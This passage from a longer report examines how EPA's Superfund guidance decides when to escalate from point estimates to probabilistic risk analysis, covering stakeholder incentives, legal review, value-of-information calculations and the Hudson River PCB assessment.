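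This solution works when extra protection is fairly cheap and does little harm. At the refuge, more cleanup would have done more damage to the habitat, so uncertainty could not be handled simply by removing more soil.

### Should the triggers have numbers?

EPA does not define "close", "clearly", "high confidence" or "sufficient". Its examples give some idea of what it has in mind, although it presents them as illustrations and not as rules:

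| Situation | EPA's response |
|---|---|
| The point estimate is 2.4 times the level of concern | Close, so the information may be insufficient |
| The point estimate is 0.66 times the level of concern | Sufficient for no action |
| The assessor is 95% confident that the RME risk is below the level of concern | No further analysis |
| Choosing a different shape for one distribution changes the 95th percentile of risk tenfold | Further evaluation may be necessary |
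| Uncertainty puts the plutonium cleanup goal anywhere from 25 to 250 picocuries per gram | The range may be too wide to set a goal |

EPA explains its lack of numerical criteria for only one technique, the repeated removal of high concentrations that it used for the lake. It says that how good the data must be depends on the certainty the decision requires, which varies from case to case.

A fixed rule for moving between tiers, such as "escalate within a factor of five", would treat an estimate from ten soil samples the same as one from 200, even though the larger sample deserves more trust. The consequences of a mistake also depend on the site. A needless cleanup wastes money at a car park, but at a wetland it may also destroy what EPA wanted to protect. With a fixed rule, a responsible party could also choose among defensible inputs to get the result it wanted.

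But discretion over when to escalate can be misused. A party that dislikes a point estimate can call it "close" and ask for a simulation, then call the simulation uncertain and ask for another. In its advice on ecological assessments, EPA warns against using probabilistic analysis simply to obtain a different risk estimate or cleanup goal. Without a stated trigger, that motive is hard to distinguish from a real need for information. Residents also have difficulty judging a manager's reasons for declaring a result sufficient and ending the analysis.

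Inconsistent decisions are another concern. In 2008, the Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council (ITRC), a state-led environmental coalition, found that the way regulators applied risk-based numerical criteria to contaminated sites introduced "orders of magnitude of variation in decision outcomes". Differences in the use of tiered approaches contributed, as did differences in sampling, site investigation, the treatment of background contamination and data interpretation. This gives some support for clearer triggers, but the regulators in that study already had numerical criteria and differed in how they used them. A numerical definition of "close" would not produce consistent decisions if one office took ten samples and another took fifty.

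A reasonable compromise is to set the numbers separately for each site before anyone sees the results. Let U be the largest factor by which the estimate could plausibly be too low, and O the largest factor by which it could plausibly be too high. The rule would be:

- take no action if estimate × U is below the level of concern
- clean up if estimate ÷ O is above it
- otherwise, consider more analysis

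Suppose the level is 1 in 10,000, U is 2 and O is 10. The manager would take no action below 0.5 in 10,000, order a cleanup above 10 in 10,000 and consider more analysis in between. The range for more analysis is wider above the level because the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Under this rule, accepting the refuge's estimate of 0.66 in 10,000 would imply that U was no more than about 1.5. EPA did not state that assumption, and stakeholders might have wanted to question it.

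U and O would still be judgements, and a party could argue for values that suit it, but the argument would happen before anyone knew which values favoured which outcome. The workplan is an obvious place to record U and O, and the data quality objectives process already requires planners to consider tolerable errors in advance.

### Judging confidence without measuring it

At Tier 1, a manager may stop if confidence in the point estimate is high. But a point estimate rarely comes with a quantitative measure of its uncertainty, so it can seem that the manager needs a higher-tier analysis to decide whether to stop.

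This is not a problem when the estimate is far from the level of concern, because a rough bound can be enough. In the earlier drinking-water example, the risk was 5.9 in 1,000,000. Suppose the person drinks 4 litres a day instead of 2, every day of the year, for 70 years instead of 30, and weighs 50 kg instead of 70. The risk rises to about 40 in 1,000,000, still well below 1 in 10,000. The assessor does not need to know how many people have this much exposure, because even their risk would be below the level of concern. Even with these assumptions, the concentration would have to be about 2.5 times higher than the estimate for the risk to reach 1 in 10,000.

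When a point estimate is near the level of concern, reasonable changes to the inputs will put it on either side, and describing the uncertainty in words will not show how likely each side is. The greatest danger is an estimate that falls slightly below the level because of something nobody has noticed, such as a missing route of exposure.

Running a simulation at every site would only partly solve this. For a preliminary ecological analysis, EPA suggests building distributions from the Tier 1 inputs, with the central tendency value as the mean and the RME value as the 95th percentile. The simulation would usefully show roughly where the point estimate falls in the distribution, but it would add almost no evidence about whether those inputs were right. EPA accepts that when assessors have to assume the distributions, the results share the uncertainty of the point estimate. Confidence in a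 single Tier 2 distribution is also largely a matter of judgement, and a Tier 3 range covers only the uncertainties the assessor has included.

The circularity can therefore arise in higher tiers too, and evidence from outside the calculation can be a more useful remedy than escalation. EPA mentions tests for lead in blood and arsenic in urine, which can show whether people's exposure resembles the model's predictions. If residents have much more arsenic in their urine than the model predicts, the assessor may have missed a source, and a two-dimensional simulation of the same model would not reveal it. Biological tests show only current or past exposure, so they cannot show what will happen if someone builds houses on the site. In 2001 such data were scarce at Superfund sites, and collecting them required help from agencies outside EPA.

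### Triggers in other tiered schemes

The World Health Organization's 2008 guidance on uncertainty in exposure assessment has four tiers, numbered 0 to 3: screening with default assumptions, a systematic description of uncertainty in words, calculations with ranges of values, and probabilistic analysis. WHO recommends matching the level of detail to the purpose of the assessment. Unlike Superfund, it makes the verbal description a separate tier. This tier requires the assessor to examine the sources of uncertainty one by one before deciding whether to calculate more, although it does not measure confidence.

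In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the National Academies recommended that EPA use a tiered approach to decide how detailed its analysis of uncertainty and variability should be, and make that choice explicit at the planning stage. The committee also wanted the analysis to help managers compare possible actions, which is a broader purpose than finding out whether a risk exceeds a level of concern. Given that purpose, a site with risk far above that level might still justify a simulation if it would help a manager choose between two remedies.

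The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires uncertainty analysis, which *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson et al., 2018) defines as identifying the limitations in scientific knowledge and evaluating their implications for the conclusions. The assessor starts at a level that suits the assessment and refines the analysis "as far as is needed or possible within the time available", whereas Superfund assessors always start with a point estimate. EFSA's stopping rule is no more precise than EPA's, but it explicitly allows assessors to stop because of a deadline. EFSA improved the guidance after a one-year trial in which every panel and unit applied the draft to at least one assessment.

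Under the draft, assessors could also shorten or omit some steps in emergencies and in routine assessments whose standard method already allows for uncertainty, according to the symposium abstract *The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)’s Approaches to Providing Guidance on Uncertainty*. As in Superfund, assessors would use sensitivity analysis to direct further work to the uncertainties where it would help most.

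The provision for routine assessments could partly solve the problem of confidence in Tier 1. EPA could compare its default point estimates with full simulations and biological measurements at a range of typical sites. If the defaults proved reliably protective for adults drinking from a contaminated well, for example, an assessor at a similar site could rely on those results instead of making a new judgment about confidence. Sites where people's habits, the chemicals or the routes of exposure are unusual would still need their own analysis.

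## Who decides, and who can object

EPA does not define words such as "close" and "sufficient," so much depends on the risk manager who applies them at each site and the risk assessor who advises the manager. Companies, states and residents can raise objections with both, but can rarely take those objections to federal court before the cleanup is finished.

### The assessor and the manager

The risk manager may be the remedial project manager, who is in charge of the site, or a more senior section chief, branch chief or division director. It can also be a group, such as a site partnering team. EPA chose the term "risk manager" to emphasise that assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it are separate activities. In 1983 a National Research Council committee had advised federal regulators to keep the two conceptually distinct. An assessor determines whether there is a risk and how large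 it is, while a manager also weighs factors such as cost and law. Without that distinction, the expected cost of a cleanup could influence the estimate of the site's risk.

Risk assessment and risk management are not done by separate organisations. The 1983 committee rejected a proposal for a single federal agency to do all risk assessments because it saw too little evidence that one structure would work better than another. At a Superfund site, the project manager and the regional risk assessor plan the analysis together. Assessors also make choices that affect policy, such as which upper confidence limit to use, which set the required level of confidence at the wildlife refuge.

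### How a request moves through EPA

Suppose a company is responsible for contaminated soil at an old factory. It thinks the default of 25 years on the job is too long for this workforce and wants to replace it with a distribution.

1. **Scoping.** The project manager meets EPA's risk assessor, the company and other stakeholders to discuss whether a simulation suits the site, who will review it and how to involve the community. EPA prefers to have this discussion early, while the sampling plan can still change.
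2. **Workplan.** The company summarises the point estimate and explains what a simulation could add. It describes its models, the source of each distribution, its method for the soil concentration and its sensitivity analysis. It also lists the software, down to the version and the random number generator.
3. **Approval.** The regional risk assessor and the project manager both have to approve the workplan. EPA tells its regions that, in general, they should not accept a probabilistic analysis without this approval.
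4. **Interim deliverables.** The company sends in parts of the work as it goes, including the computer code or spreadsheets, so that EPA can find problems before the final report.
5. **EPA review.** EPA staff examine the distributions and check the simulation results. They may bring in outside specialists.
6. **Peer review.** If the analysis is complex or uses new science, EPA may also need a formal peer review.
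7. **Comments.** EPA responds to comments on the analysis, and may have to consider rival simulations that commenters submit.
8. **Administrative record.** EPA files the documents that support its decision. For a simulation these can include the basis for each distribution, the code, the results and an account of how EPA made the tiering decisions.

The manager decides whether the site needs more analysis, and the regional assessor advises. Because two approvals are required, the assessor can also refuse to approve a badly designed simulation that the manager wants.

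### Who does the work

At some sites EPA pays for the study and has its own staff or contractors carry it out. Even then, EPA wants a written statement of work before a probabilistic analysis starts. The statement should cover the choice of distributions, the software and the comparison with the point estimate.

At other sites the responsible party does the study under a unilateral order from EPA, an administrative order to which it consents, or a court-approved consent decree. In EPA's *Administrative Settlement Agreement and Order on Consent* for the Alkali Lake site, for example, Bayer CropScience agreed to carry out the remedial investigation and feasibility study and to pay certain government costs. EPA (2022) told its regions to use an updated model agreement and statement of work in new negotiations for such agreements.

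The 2001 guidance is only advisory, but a company that has signed an order requiring an approved workplan has a legal duty to submit one. EPA therefore advises its project managers to put this requirement in the order, along with one to deliver computer code.

EPA has changed its policy on whether companies should assess the risks of their own sites. An August 1990 directive, *Performance of risk assessments in remedial investigation/feasibility studies (RI/FSs)*, assigned the risk assessment under every new order to EPA or a state, even where the company did the rest of the study. EPA's *Guidance* (1991) added model documents for this division of work.

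The Superfund reforms of the mid-1990s reversed the policy. Under the heading "Ensure Risk Assessments are Grounded in Reality", EPA promised to seek stakeholders' input and to let parties perform assessments "under the proper circumstances". A revised policy followed on January 26, 1996. The guidance on probabilistic analysis was part of the same reforms. EPA was therefore letting companies do the calculations again while it prepared to accept more complicated ones, which helps explain why the guidance contains so many controls.

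### What each side stands to gain

A responsible party has reason to want a lower risk estimate. EPA generally uses the baseline risk assessment to justify a cleanup, including one it orders a company to perform, so a company that does its own assessment may be producing evidence for an order against itself. The choice of method can also save the company a lot of money, because a simulation may allow a weaker cleanup goal than the point estimate would, as at the refuge.

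Even an honest analysis can favour the company. An analyst with the Tier 1 inputs can quickly run a preliminary simulation in private, and the company can then propose a formal one only if the result looks helpful. Every simulation that reaches EPA might be competent, but on average they would lower risk estimates more than simulations at randomly chosen sites would.

Companies also argue about inputs that site-level simulations are not allowed to change. In a letter to EPA about the Hudson River, Haggard, writing for General Electric, noted that EPA was reassessing the cancer potency of PCBs, the river's main contaminants, and was evaluating a rat study that the company had sponsored. He argued that the river's risk assessments would need to use the revised slope factors. Asking for current science is reasonable, and this request went through a national reassessment, as EPA prefers, but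 the company also had a financial interest in the result.

EPA staff have their own reasons to prefer a point estimate with default inputs. It takes less time to review, and a project manager can defend it by citing national guidance. Approving a lower estimate that proves wrong may harm residents and bring blame on the staff, while the company pays if staff keep an estimate that is too high at a site it funds. This incentive is weaker where EPA funds the cleanup, because an unnecessary cleanup uses money that other sites need. There is some evidence that the agency as a whole has been slow to adopt probabilistic methods. In a paper on these methods published 13 years after the Superfund guidance, EPA (2014) still listed encouraging their wider use as one of its goals.

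### What the parties asked for

EPA presented a draft of the guidance to stakeholders at several meetings in 1998, then took public comment on the February 2000 draft for 60 days. EPA's *Peer Review for Superfund Probabilistic Risk Guidance* (2000) describes the plan for outside review. A contractor, Eastern Research Group, would choose the panel, and nominees had to complete a conflict-of-interest form. Anyone could nominate a scientist or attend the workshop, which included limited time for public comments.

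After the comments and the review, the final text made only minor changes to that draft, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Issues New Risk Assessment Guidance*, and probabilistic analysis remained optional. Companies thus gained an accepted way to propose simulations, but EPA did not have to rely on them.

SSP, an industry group, has since complained in comments to EPA that the wider remedial investigation and feasibility study often gets bogged down in procedure, with too little attention to the "realistic risk" of a site. It wanted EPA to identify a realistic future use for each site and fit the study to that use, and to hold project managers to budgets and schedules. These aims can conflict, because a simulation may describe risk more realistically but also adds a workplan, interim deliverables and a longer review.

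Residents have often objected instead that the chosen cleanup is dangerous or inadequate. According to the Eleventh Circuit, tenants of a Florida housing complex a quarter of a mile from a former landfill and incinerator site sued over what they called deficiencies in the cleanup plan. More realistic exposure assumptions would not necessarily satisfy such residents, particularly if they led to a weaker cleanup.

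### Which safeguard answers which worry

EPA's procedures deal with several of these problems, though each leaves a gap.

| Worry | Safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A company tries many distributions and submits the most favourable | EPA approves the models and distributions before the work starts | The company may already know what result they give |
| Only the company can check the result | The company supplies its code and enough detail for others to reproduce the analysis | A reproducible analysis can still use poor data |
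| A simulation hides how far the estimate has moved from EPA's usual method | The report sets the point estimate beside the simulation and explains large differences | The manager still has to decide which deserves more trust |
| EPA staff lack the expertise to judge the work | Outside specialists can help, and complex cases may go to peer review | EPA decides whether to use them |
| EPA staff reject a simulation because they prefer defaults | EPA's 1997 policy forbids rejecting an assessment merely for using such methods | Staff can still reject it because they find the data or assumptions weak |

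The first gap is the hardest to close. Advance approval works best when nobody yet knows the result, as when planners agree on a survey before anyone collects the data. It is much weaker when the company proposes distributions from published studies, because the company can calculate the result before writing the workplan. EPA could ask companies to disclose any earlier runs, or it could test plausible alternatives to the proposed distributions itself.

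Most of these safeguards protect EPA and the public from a biased company, while only the last protects a company from a reluctant EPA. This imbalance is defensible because a company that does the assessment controls the work, and EPA sees only what the company submits. But a weak default can stay in use for years if nobody has to justify keeping it. Having EPA explain in writing whenever it refuses a workplan would be a modest remedy, consistent with its existing advice to document tiering decisions.

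### What communities can influence

Residents do not decide whether to approve the workplan, but EPA considers it important to include them in planning a probabilistic analysis and suggests discussing the proposed workplan with them and inviting comments. Many residents can judge the assumption behind a distribution, such as a limit of 26 years on how long anyone lives in the area, even though few will have a view on whether the distribution should be lognormal. That limit is much easier to change in the workplan than after the company has finished the simulation.

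Residents can also influence how EPA uses the results. In one EPA example, a site will become recreational open space, and a sensitivity analysis shows that the number of days people spend there has the strongest effect on risk. That number varies among mountain bikers, hikers, picnickers and other visitors. The community and the decision makers may then agree to focus the cleanup on protecting whichever group spends the most time there. The simulation can be used to identify that group, but the decision to protect it is a value judgment, and residents can contribute as much to it as specialists.

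Later, the public can comment on EPA's proposed cleanup, and EPA weighs community and state acceptance when it chooses a remedy. Community groups can also apply for technical assistance grants to hire an independent adviser, which makes it easier for them to question a simulation or submit their own.

### If EPA refuses or rejects an analysis

If EPA rejects a company's workplan, the company can revise it, collect better data or take the matter to more senior managers. If the company has signed a settlement with EPA, the agreement normally includes a dispute procedure in which an EPA official makes the final decision. The company can also argue that the guidance does not suit the site, since EPA invites such objections.

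Another option is to submit the simulation as a public comment. EPA's regions generally should not accept an unapproved analysis as the site's assessment, but EPA may still have to consider it when responding to comments. Residents can also use public comments to challenge a simulation that EPA has accepted.

Going to court is much harder. Section 113(h) of the Superfund law, which Congress added in 1986, bars federal courts from hearing most challenges to a cleanup that EPA has selected, with five exceptions, as the D.C. Circuit (2004) noted. The bar also covers EPA's cleanup orders. One exception applies when the government sues to recover its costs, and another when a citizen sues over a cleanup action already "taken". Suing during the study stage does not easily avoid the bar, because the law defines a removal action to include work to assess and evaluate a release. In Ebel (2008), the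 Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by landowners near a proving ground because it challenged a removal action that the government had selected.

A case from Lock Haven, Pennsylvania, shows how strict the rule can be even when the risk assessment has acknowledged faults. EPA planned to incinerate contaminated soil from the Drake Chemical site. At the public's request, it first assessed the health risks of a trial burn, held a meeting and answered written comments. In January 1996 it told the contractor to go ahead. The county commissioners and a residents' group sued, and during the hearings EPA apparently admitted problems with the assessment and agreed to keep the incinerator shut while it corrected them. The trial court then dismissed the suit because it lacked jurisdiction.

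The full Third Circuit agreed in *Clinton County Commissioners v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Stapleton, 1997) that citizens must wait until a cleanup action is complete before challenging it in court, whatever harm they allege. The decision overturned the court's 1994 ruling, which had made an exception for genuine allegations of irreparable harm. Stapleton reasoned that Congress considered delays from lawsuits more dangerous to the public than EPA's mistakes, and had substituted public comment for early court review. States could still enforce cleanup standards in federal court, and residents could apparently still bring nuisance suits in state courts.

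Congress's reasoning is persuasive when chemicals are leaking into a water supply and a lawsuit would prolong the leak. It is less persuasive when residents fear the cleanup itself, because a court cannot undo the exposure if it reviews an incinerator only after the soil has been burned. The Lock Haven suit failed, but it led EPA to agree during the hearings to correct its assessment.

A company that defies a cleanup order and waits for EPA to sue can then defend itself in court, but if it loses, it may face daily fines and damages of up to three times the government's costs. In *General Electric Co. v. Whitman*, General Electric argued that this combination of penalties and delayed review violated its constitutional right to due process. EPA replied that the company could not bring even this challenge until the agency sued to enforce a cleanup. The D.C. Circuit let the challenge proceed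 in 2004, but General Electric lost on the constitutional question in 2010. Instead of defying an order, a company can complete the work, petition for reimbursement and sue if EPA refuses.

A court reviewing a cleanup can generally consider only the administrative record, and the challenger has to show that EPA's decision was arbitrary or unlawful. A company that wants to argue years later that EPA wrongly rejected its simulation therefore needs the workplan, the code and its objections in the record from the start. Residents who think EPA wrongly accepted a simulation also need their comments in the record.

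## What each tier costs and when it is worth paying

The computing for a simulation is cheap, and most of the cost comes from collecting data, choosing and defending distributions, and reviewing and explaining the work. Every step in getting the simulation approved, from the workplan to the administrative record, takes somebody's time, and people near the site wait longer for a decision.

### Where the time and money go

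In its 2001 advice on cost and schedule, EPA wrote that a probabilistic analysis can "sometimes add time and cost", but gave no cost or duration for any tier. In 2014 it wrote that such analyses need "substantially more resources" than assessments built on default values, again without a figure. A manager who needs a budget therefore has to get a site-specific estimate. The table shows what that estimate would have to cover, based on EPA's descriptions of the work and on how the methods operate.

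| Cost | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Site samples; defaults for most other inputs | Often nothing new for a preliminary run; perhaps a local survey for a refined one | Often nothing new for a first two-dimensional run; new measurements for Bayesian updating |
| Inputs | One value for each | A distribution, with limits, for each important input | Separate distributions for variability and uncertainty |
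| Computing | Minutes | Minutes | More calculations, but still cheap for a simple equation |
| Review | Familiar methods | Workplan, code and distributions; sometimes peer review | Revised workplan; more specialised reviewers |
| Explanation | A few numbers | A distribution and the choice of a percentile | A range around each percentile |

These costs add up because a higher tier does not replace a lower one. An assessor who runs a simulation still has to present the point estimate. Moving up another tier requires a revised workplan that includes the previous simulation, its sensitivity analysis and a point estimate based on any new data.

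Review alone can take a lot of work. EPA's example workplan has 13 elements, and its reviewer checklist has 27. Reviewers check, for instance, that the units in each equation balance, that the limits on each distribution make sense and that the high percentiles are stable.

EPA has given different answers on whether a simulation needs more data than a point estimate. In one appendix to the guidance, EPA wrote that it does not necessarily need more, and three pages later that it often does. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making* (Hetes and Gallagher, 2014), a question-and-answer paper for EPA managers, says that it generally does, although some of the additional data may already be in the dataset used for the point estimate. The answers fit different stages of the work. At the hypothetical wildlife refuge, the preliminary simulation needed no new fieldwork, while the refined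 one used a survey of 20 biologists.

Existing data can also be expensive to use. Hetes and Gallagher advise managers to find out whether the data are electronic or on paper, and whether EPA staff can do or review the analysis. Staff can sometimes do a simple sensitivity analysis, but complicated work may require outside specialists or models that EPA does not have.

Many assessments could share some of these costs. EPA's pesticide office uses a standard probabilistic model of what people eat, and EPA expects such standard methods to make probabilistic analysis more routine. Superfund had no default distributions, so each site had to bear that cost itself. Early planning can also save money, because one round of sampling may then be enough for both the point estimate and the simulation.

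EPA notes that a probabilistic analysis may add little when preventing the exposure would cost less than the analysis. If a crew could dig out a small patch of soil for $30,000, a $100,000 study of whether to dig would waste money whatever its result. For larger decisions, the manager needs a way to compare the cost of a study with the benefit of a better choice.

### Putting a value on information

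Value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning more before making it. EPA explains how to calculate it in an appendix on advanced methods. The analyst starts with a loss function, which gives the loss from each decision in each possible state of the site. These losses can include money, harm to health and other consequences, such as lost revenue if the land turns out to be unfit for its planned use. The expected loss of a decision is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

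EPA defines three quantities, each a difference between two expected losses.

The expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) measures what a manager gains by taking account of uncertainty that is already known:

EVIU = expected loss of the decision based on the point estimate − lowest expected loss of any decision, given the uncertainty

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) measures the gain from a particular study, such as 30 more soil samples:

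EVSI = lowest expected loss now − average, over all possible study results, of the lowest expected loss after each result

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) measures the gain from removing all uncertainty:

EVPI = lowest expected loss now − expected loss if the manager always knew the true state of the site

No real study removes all uncertainty, so EVPI is an upper limit on what any study can be worth. If a proposed study costs more than EVPI, the manager can reject it without examining its design.

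### A $5 million cleanup

Suppose, for illustration, that cleaning up a site costs $5 million and removes all danger. Leaving the site alone costs $20 million, mostly from illness, if it is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. If the chance of danger is 0.3, leaving it alone has an expected cost of $6 million (0.3 × $20 million), which is $1 million more than the cleanup.

1. Leaving the site alone has an expected loss of 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million.
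2. Cleaning it up costs $5 million whether or not it is dangerous, so cleaning is the better choice.
3. A manager who knew the truth would clean the site only if it was dangerous, for an expected cost of 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million.
4. Perfect information is therefore worth $5 million − $1.5 million = $3.5 million.

The whole $3.5 million comes from avoiding a needless cleanup, which has a 70% chance of happening if the manager acts now.

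If the chance of danger is only 0.02, leaving the site alone is better, with an expected loss of $0.4 million. Perfect information would lower that to $0.1 million, so it is worth at most $0.3 million. Here the benefit comes from the small chance of discovering a danger the manager would otherwise have missed.

| Chance of danger | Expected loss if left alone ($m) | Better choice now | Expected loss with perfect information ($m) | Value of perfect information ($m) |
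|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | Leave | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 2 | Leave | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | Either | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.30 | 6 | Clean up | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.60 | 12 | Clean up | 3 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 19 | Clean up | 4.75 | 0.25 |

Information is worth most when the chance that the site is dangerous is 0.25, because cleaning up the site and leaving it alone then have the same expected loss. That break-even chance is the cost of the cleanup divided by the cost of leaving a dangerous site alone. The further the chance is from 0.25, the less likely a study is to change the decision, which supports EPA's advice to consider a simulation mainly when the point estimate is near the level of concern. EPA also observed that sites are usually either heavily or only marginally contaminated. If so, most sites are near the top or bottom of the table, where more analysis is worth little.

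The same figures show that a tiered process can save money on studies but lose it on dangerous sites that Tier 1 misses. Suppose a full study costs $500,000 and Tier 1 settles 80 sites out of 100. Skipping the study at those 80 saves $40 million. But each dangerous site that Tier 1 wrongly passes costs $15 million more than cleaning it up would have. If the studies would have caught three such sites, the added cost is $45 million, which is more than the process saved.

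EVIU can be large even when new information is worth little. Suppose the chance is 0.02 and a very cautious point estimate leads the manager to order the cleanup. The cleanup costs $5 million, while leaving the site alone has an expected loss of $0.4 million, so accounting for the uncertainty is worth $4.6 million. That is about 15 times the value of perfect information, and it requires no new data. If the point estimate had led the manager to leave the site alone, EVIU would be zero.

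### Studies that can be wrong

Real studies misclassify some sites. Suppose a round of soil sampling flags 90% of dangerous sites but also 20% of safe ones, and that before sampling, a site has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous.

1. The chance of a dangerous site that the study flags is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
2. The chance of a safe site that it flags is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the total chance of a flag is 0.41.
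3. A flagged site has a 66% chance of being dangerous (0.27 ÷ 0.41), and the manager cleans it up.
4. An unflagged site has a 5% chance of being dangerous (0.03 ÷ 0.59), and the manager leaves it alone.
5. The expected loss is 0.41 × $5 million for cleanups plus 0.03 × $20 million for missed dangers, or $2.65 million.

The study is worth $5 million − $2.65 million = $2.35 million, about two-thirds of the value of perfect information. Less accurate studies are worth less:

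| Dangerous sites flagged | Safe sites flagged | Value if the chance of danger is 0.3 ($m) | Value if it is 0.02 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 20% | 2.35 | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.1 | 0 |
| 55% | 45% | 0 | 0 |

A study can provide evidence and still be useless for the decision. If the chance of danger starts at 2%, a flag from the 90% study raises it to about 8%. A cleanup isn't worthwhile below 25%, so the manager would leave the site alone whatever the study found.

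For a real site, the analyst has to consider many possible concentrations and study results. EPA describes a method called preposterior analysis, which works through the results a study might give before anyone carries it out:

1. Take one outcome from an existing simulation and treat it as true.
2. Generate the data that the proposed study might collect if it were.
3. Use those data to update the probabilities of all the outcomes, as in Bayesian Monte Carlo analysis.
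4. Find the decision with the lowest expected loss and record that loss.
5. Repeat for every outcome and average the recorded losses.

With 10,000 outcomes, step 3 requires 100 million updates. A modern computer can handle that, but someone has to write the code and someone else has to check it.

The method can compare several sampling plans, which is useful because each extra sample reduces uncertainty less than the one before. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. At the refuge, going from 15 samples to 60 would roughly halve the uncertainty, and halving it again would take 240 samples in total. If every sample costs the same, the second halving would cost four times as much as the first.

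### The cost of waiting

A study's price does not include the harm to people who stay exposed while it goes on. The full comparison is:

net value of a study = EVSI − price of the study − expected cost of delay

Suppose the $20 million loss at a dangerous site builds up evenly over 20 years, or $1 million a year, and the 90% study takes two years. Without the study, the manager would clean up at once. With it, there is a 27% chance that the site is dangerous and the study flags it, in which case the cleanup starts two years late. The expected cost of that delay is 0.27 × $2 million = $0.54 million, which lowers the value of the study from $2.35 million to $1.81 million before subtracting its price.

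If the same harm built up over five years instead, waiting two years would have an expected cost of $2.16 million. The study would then be worth only $0.19 million, and a manager who paid more than that would have done better to clean up immediately. How quickly harm accumulates can therefore matter as much as the study's accuracy.

If temporary protection such as bottled water prevented 90% of the harm during the two years, the expected cost of delay would fall from $2.16 million to about $0.22 million, plus the price of the water. The participants can also shorten the delay by comparing remedies during the study.

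A delay can damage trust even if it harms nobody, because residents can't easily tell a useful study from a way of putting off a cleanup. The obstacles to probabilistic analysis that EPA lists include difficult communication with stakeholders and the appearance of regulatory delay when analysts run many scenarios through several models.

They have some reason to be suspicious, because a company that pays for the cleanup but not for the illness values a study differently. The 90% study has a 59% chance of not flagging the site, which would save the company $5 million. The study is therefore worth 0.59 × $5 million = $2.95 million to the company, compared with $2.35 million when the harm from missed dangers is also counted. The company also loses nothing by waiting two years and keeps its money longer, so it may pay for a study that leaves everyone else worse off.

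### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations require the probability that the site is dangerous, and a manager who knew that probability might not need a simulation. EPA's flow chart has the same problem. The assessor performs the probabilistic analysis if the expected value of including uncertainty exceeds the cost, but EPA's method for calculating that value starts with Monte Carlo results.

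The calculation needs a probability distribution that describes uncertainty about the site, such as the one from the outer loop of a two-dimensional analysis. An ordinary Tier 2 simulation would not supply this, because its results usually describe variation among people.

A rough probability is often enough to decide whether a study is worth buying. If the 90% study costs $500,000 and causes no delay, it is worth buying when the chance of danger is between about 10% and 64%. A manager who believes the chance is between 20% and 50% can therefore buy it without settling on a number. The assessor could base such a range on a preliminary simulation of the main uncertainties, or on how often similar sites turned out to need a cleanup.

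The manager can also ask what would change the decision. If the chance of danger is 0.3, cleaning up is the better choice as long as leaving a dangerous site alone would cost more than about $17 million. People who disagree about whether that cost is $20 million or $50 million can still agree on the cleanup.

By the same break-even analysis, EPA's 95% upper confidence limit on the soil concentration, which sets the cleanup threshold at a 5% chance of unacceptable risk, minimises expected loss only if the loss from leaving a dangerous site alone is 20 times the cost of cleaning it up. At the refuge, where one method gave a 13% chance, cleanup was worthwhile if that ratio was above about eight.

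Rough probabilities are least reliable when the manager is overconfident. If the evidence supports a 20% chance of danger but the manager believes it is 2%, the apparent value of perfect information falls from $3 million to $0.3 million, so the analysis that could correct the mistake looks less worthwhile. Calculating the value for a wide range of probabilities reduces this problem.

### What the loss function leaves out

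Risk increases gradually, but the example treats a site as either dangerous or safe. A site at 1.1 in 10,000 does only slightly more harm than one at 0.9 in 10,000, even though the usual boundary for action lies between them. If the losses from two decisions are similar, EPA advises spending little more effort on choosing between them. A study that only showed which side of the boundary a site was on could therefore be worth much less than the example suggests.

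A harder problem is that the value of information depends on the number of people exposed. If 4,000 people each have an added lifetime cancer risk of 5 in 10,000, we expect two extra cancers. At $10 million each, that is the $20 million loss in the example. If only 40 people live near the site, the same individual risk gives an expected loss of $0.2 million, so a $5 million cleanup would never be the cheaper choice and perfect information would be worth nothing.

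Superfund's risk range applies to individual risk, so a risk of 5 in 10,000 exceeds it whether 40 or 4,000 people live at the site. An analysis that only added up expected losses would give small communities less protection than the regulation does. A manager can avoid this by treating the limit on individual risk as a requirement and using value of information only to decide how thoroughly to check whether the site meets it. EPA acknowledges that a loss function may be hard to write as an equation when a decision has several goals or several decision makers, as Superfund decisions often do.

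## What happened at real sites

When a first estimate is far above the level of concern, more analysis should rarely change the decision. The best-documented Superfund simulation, for the Hudson River in New York, fits that expectation. Few others are documented in comparable detail. EPA's 2014 white paper on probabilistic methods contains 16 case studies from across the agency, and the only two from Superfund are parts of the Hudson assessment.

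EPA finished the Hudson assessment in November 2000, 13 months before it issued the guidance on tiers. The assessment can therefore show what a simulation adds to a point estimate, but it doesn't test the guidance.

### The Hudson before the simulation

General Electric released PCBs, a group of 209 industrial chemicals that break down slowly, into the upper river. EPA made its first cleanup decision there in 1984 without a risk assessment, and capped deposits that contained more than 5 mg/kg of PCBs. In *Human Health and Ecological Risks*, EPA specialists Olsen and DeBofsky (2025) reviewed whether the assumptions behind EPA's cleanup levels were still valid. They couldn't do this for the 5 mg/kg figure because it had not come from a risk assessment.

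For the river sediment, EPA did assess the risk. EPA's *Executive Summary Human Health Risk Assessment* (1999) covers the stretch from Hudson Falls to the dam at Troy and gives these point estimates for people who eat the fish:

| | Central tendency | Reasonable maximum exposure (RME) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pound fish meals a year | 6 | 51 |
| Years of exposure, for cancer | 12 | 40 |
| PCBs lost in cooking | 20% | None |
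| Cancer risk, per 10,000 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Hazard index for other harms | 10 | 116 |

The RME cancer risk was ten times the upper end of the Superfund risk range, and the RME hazard index was more than 100 times the reference level of 1. Swimming, wading and breathing the air near the river gave much lower risks, none above 1 in 100,000.

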